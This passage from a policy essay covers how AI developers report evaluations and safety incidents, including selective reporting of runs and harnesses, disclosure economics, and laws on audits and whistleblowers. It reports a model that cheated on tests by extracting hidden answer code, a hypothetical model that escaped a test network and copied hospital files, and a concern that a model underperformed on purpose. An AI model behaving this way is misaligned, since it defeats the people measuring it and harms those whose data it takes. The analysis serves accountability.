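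Hugging Face published code from the attack 16 days after cutting the agents off, which suggests some technical details become safe to release fairly quickly. But it was describing its own systems and could check its own repairs. If Northmere describes a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations use, it may not know how many have installed the fix. It could reasonably withhold the details for months, provided it says it is doing so and sets a date to reconsider.

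Security is a poor reason to withhold facts that would not help an attacker, such as the time a manager received a warning. It is also a doubtful reason to omit the whole prompt in the Hugging Face case. Forlini explains that ExploitGym comes with a few standard prompt templates that companies can use or adapt. If OpenAI used one, it could name the template and describe any changes, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker.

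Deleting names is not enough to protect personal data. A report that gives a patient's age, rare illness and date of admission may identify her to anyone who knows her. Northmere should ask the hospital to check the text before publication, but only for details that could identify patients or help an intruder. The hospital should not be able to remove the account of the February escape.

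## Reporting evaluation results fairly

A developer can also mislead readers with the results of planned tests. Suppose Northmere runs its network-testing model ten times on the same 100 tasks, publishes the highest score and doesn't disclose the other nine. The score is real, but it makes the model look better than it is. A developer can get the same effect by choosing the harness, model version, set of tasks or scoring rule that gives the best result, or by leaving out a test that went badly.

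### The best of ten runs

Suppose that Northmere's model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task, that the tasks are equally hard, and that success on one does not affect the others. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the best run will score about 50 + 1.54 × 5, or 58 per cent.

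| Number of runs | Best score, on average | Worst score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 47% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

If a rival with an equally good model ran the test once, Northmere would appear to lead by 8 points on average. The mean of all ten runs would have been much more informative, because its standard error is only about 1.6 points.

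Repeating a test leaves less room to select a favourable result if the model tends to solve the same tasks each time, but Northmere could select tasks instead. If the 100 tasks covered ten topics equally, the model would score about 74 per cent on average on its best topic in a single run, even if its true success rate were 50 per cent on every topic.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 11 open-weight models and found that reporting the score of the best tuned configuration consistently overstated performance. Researchers call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that public leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability. It recommends that developers claim a record only if their lead is larger than this overstatement.

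### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can affect an evaluation result far more than chance does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the lowest and highest results in context.

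| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What a reader might conclude from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can do almost two weeks of work |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | It can do nearly seven weeks of work |

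Counting every case of cheating as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these cases as successes credits the model for finding bugs in the test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers would have had reason to doubt that classification if they had seen only the figure of "over 270 hours", and would probably have accepted it if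 they had seen only "11.3 hours".

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another.

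The lower score came from the standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize says the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with features its developer designed.

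OpenAI had already argued for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The argument is reasonable because customers can use the same settings.

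Readers would conclude that Astra still had considerable trouble with the games if they saw only its score of 62.7 per cent with one harness, or that it had mastered them if they saw only its 99.9 per cent with another. Either conclusion is fair if the reader knows which harness produced the score.

The comparison with other models was much more misleading. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra at 99.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that the other scores came from the standard one. TNW (2026), a technology news site, repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage. It acknowledged the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, still an eightfold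 difference. The article also reported that Nvidia had built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, which readers could not have inferred from the 30.2 per cent in OpenAI's table.

ARC Prize ran the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. OpenAI used the highest score in its announcement and stated that its scores were the highest achieved at any effort level. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an earlier draft for journalists had given 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

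### Scores that change or never appear

Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several other scores had changed after publication, some in favour of Anthropic's models. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back in little more than a day. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

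Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card for Astra did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether the change in the score was noise. With 200 questions, a difference between 4.2 and 2 per cent could easily be chance, but with 5,000, something about the model, the settings or the scoring had almost certainly changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested that companies should say what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would take them very little effort.

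In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 published results. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

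Scores that developers never publish are harder to study. *GardenBench* (2026) argues that developers publish results on the benchmarks where their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed. But a missing score does not prove that a model did badly. Developers may skip a test because it is too easy for their models or because of its cost. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published score on MMLU, an older knowledge test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the best models now score above 90 per cent on it.

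Safety results are missing more often than capability results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that the developers of 25 of 30 AI agents had disclosed no internal safety results. Nine of the 30 had capability scores, often without accompanying safety evaluations.

OpenAI published some unfavourable results for Astra. Its tables show Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 65.0 to 57.2 per cent, and OpenAI admits in the announcement that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. However, the announcement's opening paragraph mentions only tests on which Astra did extremely well.

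### Why weak tests can make a model look safe

Northmere wants a high score when it is selling its model, but a low one when it is arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. To get a low score, it could report the worst of ten runs or put little effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. Elicitation may require better prompts, more tools, extra training or more time. If Northmere gave its model one attempt and no tools, a low escape rate would reveal little about what a determined attacker could make the model do.

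*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers arguing for their own model's safety may choose tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. It describes this as motivated reasoning, which can affect honest people too.

A test's format can also hide progress by accident. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. OpenAI's report gave its o3 model and the older o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a multiple-choice test about fixing problems in virology experiments. When the test's creator used a harder format, in which a model had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that the new model was no better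 at virology, but this does not look like concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and the creator recommended the harder one only later.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and might have matched them on three more, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. None of the three companies fully described its elicitation methods. Their reports were among the most detailed of their time, and companies may have improved their reporting since.

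In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that elicitation should match the effort of a motivated attacker, but admit that somebody could always improve the score further and that there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating scores for dangerous capabilities as lower bounds and publishing results both with and without safeguards. Publishing both is especially useful because customers use the model with its safeguards on, but someone who stole the weights could remove them.

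Developers sometimes want high scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because some customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's announcement of Astra presents the model's perfect score on ExploitBench as an achievement. ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn software flaws into attacks. The announcement later cites the model's cyber abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards. Developers are probably most tempted to test weakly for abilities that nobody wants to buy, such as hiding bad behaviour from monitors.

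### The expert witness's duty

English courts have long dealt with experts whose clients want a particular answer. In the 1993 shipping insurance case *The Ikarian Reefer*, Mr Justice Cresswell set out the duties expert witnesses owe the court. EWI's *Ikarian Reefer*, published by a professional body for expert witnesses, gives the full list. Experts must be independent and never argue as advocates. They must state their assumptions and consider facts that could weaken their opinion. If they lack enough data, they must call the opinion provisional, and if they change their mind about something material, they must tell the other side without delay. They must hand over the calculations and measurements they refer to.

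Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules now governs experts in English civil cases. Under rule 35.3, quoted in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35*, the expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. The opposing party can send the expert written questions about their report.

An employee who tests Northmere's model has no such overriding duty, and neither does an outside evaluator. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

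Adopting the expert's duty would not solve the problem of selection, because a party can consult several honest experts and use only the most helpful one. The English Court of Appeal partly addressed this problem in *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), when it held that a judge could make a claimant disclose an earlier expert's report as a condition of relying on a new one. A regulator could similarly refuse to accept Northmere's favourable evaluation until it had seen the others. The duty also does not guarantee honesty, as the Fujitsu expert's failure to disclose Horizon bugs showed.

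### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medicine addressed the problem earlier in the process by asking researchers to state what they would measure before they saw the results. Public registries for clinical trials opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require registration before the first patient enrolled. US law now requires registration of certain trials within 21 days of first enrolment and a summary of results within 12 months of the main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

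Many researchers still depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined evidence on more than 6,000 studies, almost all medical. It estimated that between 29 and 37 per cent had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, the main result a study sets out to measure. The estimate includes some changes that the researchers had disclosed. One trial registered sharpness of vision at six months but published the rate of short-sightedness over three years.

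Disclosure was much worse in a smaller sample. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched primary outcomes and that none of the 23 articles disclosed the switch. Of the 16 switches whose direction was clear, only six favoured a statistically significant result, so carelessness may explain many of the changes. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials of digestive and liver treatments. The most common was a different measurement date, but 21 trials had dropped a registered outcome.

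Other trials go unreported. *Towards monitoring of global health research* followed 200 trials and found results for only 58 per cent within four years of completion. Companies may register their trials more reliably than other sponsors do. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that about a quarter of trials without industry sponsors had not been properly registered in advance, compared with 7.8 per cent of industry-sponsored trials.

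Registration has therefore not stopped selective reporting, but it has allowed researchers to measure it. Nobody can produce similar figures for AI evaluations, because there is usually no earlier plan to compare with the published report. The medical evidence also suggests that somebody must be given the job of comparing the plan with the report. In one experiment, sending journals' peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce the discrepancies.

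### Registering AI tests

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require researchers to register experiments in advance, but *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that it is possible. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered those configurations, their rules for excluding data and the types of future model they would test. They then applied the plan to six models released later, so they could not have chosen settings to suit those models.

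Developers test a model too often during training to register every run. But they could register the tests they will use to decide whether to release the model and to support their public claims, before running them on the final version.

The best objection to registration is that tests for danger have to be flexible. If an engineer discovers on the third day that Northmere's model escapes more often when it can write its own tools, she should investigate, even though the plan didn't include it. Registration need not prevent this. Northmere should be free to add tests, as long as it labels them as additions and still reports the ones it planned.

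### What an evaluation report should contain

No law requires everything in the list below. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new models, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it does not require them to report how many attempts they made. The list draws partly on *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and on the failures described above.

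| Item | What the developer should report | What it could show only to a trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests planned and run | Every test registered for the release decision, and any that it dropped or added | The content of sensitive tests, but not how many there were |
| Attempts | The number of runs, harnesses, settings and model versions it tried, with the average score as well as the best | Nothing |
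| Elicitation effort | The prompts, tools, extra training and staff time, and whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped | Prompts or methods that would help an attacker |
| Exclusions | Which runs and tasks it left out, why, and the result with them included | The test questions |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks, an interval, and the results under other reasonable scoring rules | Nothing |
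| Who ran the tests | Who chose, ran, scored and paid for them, and who could edit the report | The names of individual staff |
| Results that cut the other way | Unfavourable scores and reviewers' objections, next to the main claim | Details of a weakness that others could exploit, but not its existence |

A vague answer about elicitation would be of little use. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, could record whether researchers had described their prompting strategy but not whether the strategy was good. Readers get a better idea of the effort if the report states how much staff time went into elicitation and whether the score was still rising or had levelled off.

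Outside reviewers can help with the last item by arguing against the developer's conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's claim that a model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. The reviewers objected that the tests were narrow and that the company had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

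For Northmere's network-testing model, a short report might read:

> We registered four tests of whether the model could escape from a closed network, and ran all four. In the main test it escaped in 12 of 200 runs (6 per cent; 95 per cent interval 3 to 10). We left out 14 further runs because the test machine crashed. Counting all 14 as escapes would raise the rate to 12 per cent. Two engineers spent nine days improving the model's prompts and tools, and its performance was still improving when they stopped. Our own staff ran and scored every test. In the fourth test, which we had expected the model to fail, it escaped in 31 of 100 runs.

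### What developers can register privately

Northmere has reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, future models might learn the answers during training, and a reader could learn something dangerous from a detailed biological test. Commercial secrecy is a weaker argument for hiding the number of attempts, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from that number about how the model works.

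*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers could give outside evaluators full internal reports, redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results or restricting access to the riskiest reports. Under the STREAM standard, a developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit for it if a third party attests to the missing information. Both arrangements need a reader outside the developer, as METR was for Anthropic's 2025 risk report.

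Private registration would also need a safeguard against selective reporting. Northmere could prove the date of a secret test plan by publishing its hash, but it could register ten different plans this way and reveal only the one that suited the results. A regulator or another trusted body should therefore hold the plans and publish a numbered, dated entry for each, without its contents. Northmere could amend a plan before seeing any results if it gave a reason, which the body would keep on file. If Northmere reported on plan 3 and never mentioned plans 1 and 2, anyone could ask what had happened to them.

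## Penalties, protections and the incentive to stay silent

Northmere could draft a fair report about its model and then decide not to publish it. Nobody outside the company knows about the February escape, and a report would help the hospital's lawyers. Whether Northmere benefits from staying silent depends on what outsiders infer from its silence and on how the law treats a company that discloses an incident.

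### When silence gives bad news away

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed that a company may gain nothing by hiding bad news. Suppose every AI developer has tested its safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1 and can prove its score. Customers know this, and they know that all scores are equally likely. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume that each had the average score, 0.5. Any developer with a higher score would then publish it. Customers would realise that the rest scored between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish.

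The argument fails if outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose. For months, nobody drew any conclusion from OpenAI's silence about its agents' messages on a German wiki, because nobody expected a report.

### How bad news can hide

In a 1985 model by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, a company has no evidence with probability q and cannot prove that it has none. One developer might have skipped the test or lost the logs, so another with a terrible score can stay silent and hope that customers think it did the same.

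Developers with evidence will publish scores above some cut-off, t, and hide scores below it. The silent group therefore contains a share q of all developers that have no evidence, with an average score of 1/2, and a share (1 − q)t that are hiding a bad score, with an average of t/2. Customers' best estimate of a silent developer's score is

[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t].

A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives

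(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √q/(1 + √q).

| Chance of having no evidence (q) | Scores that stay hidden | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The worst 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | The worst 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | The worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Better monitoring therefore makes it harder for developers to hide evidence, because fewer of them can plausibly claim to have none. But this only works if outsiders know about the monitoring. If Northmere secretly installs excellent logging, it can still pretend that it kept no records, an excuse that a public rule on logging would remove.

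Dye's result depends on the assumptions that companies can hide evidence but not falsify it, that publishing costs nothing, and that customers know q and draw the right conclusions. Real customers may be too trusting. In laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not suspicious enough of players who withheld a number.

Publishing is also expensive if it leads to lawsuits. Suppose every developer has evidence, but publishing it lowers the developer's payoff by c, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the scores. A developer at the cut-off score t is indifferent between publishing, which is worth t − c, and silence, which is worth t/2, so t = 2c. If c were 0.1, the worst fifth of scores would stay hidden even with perfect monitoring.

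### When it pays not to look

In Dye's model, chance determines which companies have evidence, but real developers decide how hard to look for it, and penalties can affect that decision.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Northmere's old transcripts contain another escape. A search would cost $100,000 and would certainly find any escape, which Northmere would then have to report, paying a $1 million penalty. The expected cost of searching is therefore $100,000 + 10% × $1 million, or $200,000. If Northmere doesn't search, outsiders have only a 20 per cent chance of discovering an escape, so the expected penalty is 10% × 20% × $1 million, or $20,000.

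A company that cared only about these costs would search only if the penalty for an escape that outsiders found first was above $10 million. If the regulator waived the penalty for escapes that companies found and reported themselves, $5 million would be enough. These figures leave out the benefit of fixing the fault, which would persuade a responsible company to search anyway.

A badly drafted reporting law can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company benefits from doing it badly or not at all. The law therefore has to require an adequate assessment as well as a report.

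### Liability for false or misleading statements

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The amount is small for the biggest companies, since one with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

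The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. It would forbid developers from knowingly conveying a "false impression", which should cover half-truths. But the ban applies only to the report a developer publishes with a new model, so it would not cover Northmere's reassuring paragraph about the hospital. Existing federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about something material, but it would not cover a misleading blog post, which is not a statement to an agency.

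Securities law protects investors, so it does little for a patient whose records Northmere's model copied. Consumer law is broader. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The main weakness of Section 5 is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It normally obtains an order, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach.

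Staying silent can be a crime once an investigation is under way. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber, hackers took data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of concealing a felony and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, a charge that was possible only because the investigation was already open. He received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

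That precedent matters to AI developers because the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the agency can demand documents and written answers from them.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Hawley will then be in the minority, which normally cannot issue subpoenas. But the subject is unlikely to disappear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

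### Adverse inferences

Courts reached a similar conclusion long before Grossman and Milgrom did. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless he did, and to set the damages accordingly.

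An adverse inference is fair only if the silent party probably has the evidence. In Dye's model, if 25 per cent of developers have no evidence to disclose, a court that assumed the worst about every silent developer would be wrong about half of them. If only 1 per cent have none, it would be wrong about one in ten. This risk of error is a good reason for American judges to require proof of intent before they draw an inference from a lost log. The lower error rate when few developers lack evidence also suggests that courts could be stricter where the law requires developers to keep the log.

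The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, uses a stronger version of this tool. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It would not help the hospital, because only individuals can claim under it. It also does not cover a research model that nobody has put on the market.

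Adverse inferences also require a lawsuit, and the hospital cannot sue over a break-in that it has never heard of.

### Whistleblower protection

An employee can reveal an incident that outsiders don't know to ask about. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or somebody inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting anonymously.

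SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover the engineer who wrote Northmere's February memo if her job is building test networks. Stolen hospital files may also fall well short of a catastrophic risk. Other California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but a company can be reckless without breaking any law. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists as recipients of protected reports, so it would not clearly protect people like those who told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had met resistance.

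A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and independent contractors. According to Congress Docket, they could report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators, Congress or their supervisors, and complain to the Secretary of Labor if their employer retaliated. The complaint procedure follows the one for aviation workers. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, says the bill meets most of the requirements for a strong law but proposes five categories of amendments. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

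The FRONTIER Act could have included similar protection. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which had a part on whistleblowers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the later bill for leaving this out. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the government confidentially, but an engineer who did so would have to rely on other laws to keep her job.

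### Confidential reports and limited immunity

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a hill while approaching an airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots that they could misread the approach instructions, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, but not for a crime, an accident or a deliberate act. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

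Denmark's experience gives a better idea of how many reports fear had suppressed. In 2001 the country made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for honest mistakes, but they could be punished for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is strong evidence that controllers had been keeping quiet, though it does not show how many accidents the scheme prevented.

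People may fail to report an event because they don't realise they should, as well as out of fear. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers had identified among Medicare patients. Staff had not considered most of the unreported events reportable. An AI developer's employees could easily make the same mistake with an agent that leaves a note for another agent, so immunity needs to come with clear examples of what to report.

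Companies can also get leniency from the FAA if they report their own violations before the agency finds out and then fix the problem. This leniency is dangerous if nobody checks that the company has stopped the violation. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them, and an FAA supervisor allowed this. Inspectors later found cracks in six of them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

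AI has few comparable schemes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The AI Incident Reporting Act proposed in the US Congress would protect sensitive information in developers' reports and let developers file an incomplete first report in good faith, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

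### Compulsory audits and the FRONTIER Act

An audit can find what a developer has not reported. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first, as OpenAI did with METR. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. The government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable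 fix. This would give the verifier a reason to find faults, even though the developer chooses and pays it.

The audits concern catastrophic risk, so they might never examine a break-in at one hospital. The annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass, although the bill would let the government set minimum requirements.

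These provisions are not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

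The original version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19 Trahan outlined a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force, but she still had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, she will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

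### Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill

Britain is considering the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would create criminal penalties for a lack of candour. The bill is widely known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 football supporters. Police officers altered witness statements afterwards, and the families spent decades trying to establish the truth.

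The Hillsborough Law bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and would make it an offence to mislead the public. Some private companies would also owe the duty of candour. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the government's example of a contractor whose defective software harms the public, as in the Horizon scandal. If Northmere supplied a model to a public hospital and an inquiry followed, the company might have to volunteer its February memo.

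The duty would probably not apply if Northmere's model broke into a hospital that had never been a Northmere customer. It covers companies that have a contract with a public authority or health and safety responsibilities connected with the incident, and Northmere may have neither. It also applies only if someone opens an inquiry or investigation, which is unlikely while the incident remains secret.

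The House of Commons backed the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Duty of candour*, 2026), and the bill passed its second reading in the House of Lords on September 1 (Major, *Hillsborough Law update*). In October, UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill* listed proposed changes that the Lords had not yet decided on. The law firm Weightmans thinks the bill could become law in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Hillsborough Law*).

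### Does punishing candour reward silence?

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, uses the number of cases that OpenAI reported to the state's investigators. A competitor that has never searched its transcripts has no such number for anyone to quote. In the disclosure model, this kind of scrutiny deters companies from publishing, so more bad news stays hidden.

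Candour does not always lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues later found that new claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. An AI developer that wanted a similar result would have to offer compensation as well as explanations.

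The opposing argument is that outsiders cannot tell a candid developer from one that publishes a few minor incidents to look candid. Even an honest developer can be wrong, as Anthropic was when its first review missed the January break-in. Rewarding voluntary reports without checking them could therefore reward developers for public relations. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop an AI system. The same right would let them check a developer's report.

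The first argument justifies a lower penalty for a company that reports promptly, and the second justifies making that reduction conditional on an audit. Northmere should pay the state less if it reports the February escape before anyone else finds it, gives investigators the transcripts and fixes its test environments. If it hides the escape and is caught, it should pay much more, to offset the chance that nobody would have found out. The hospital's compensation should be the same either way, because Northmere's honesty about how it lost control of the model doesn't make the patients' files any less exposed.
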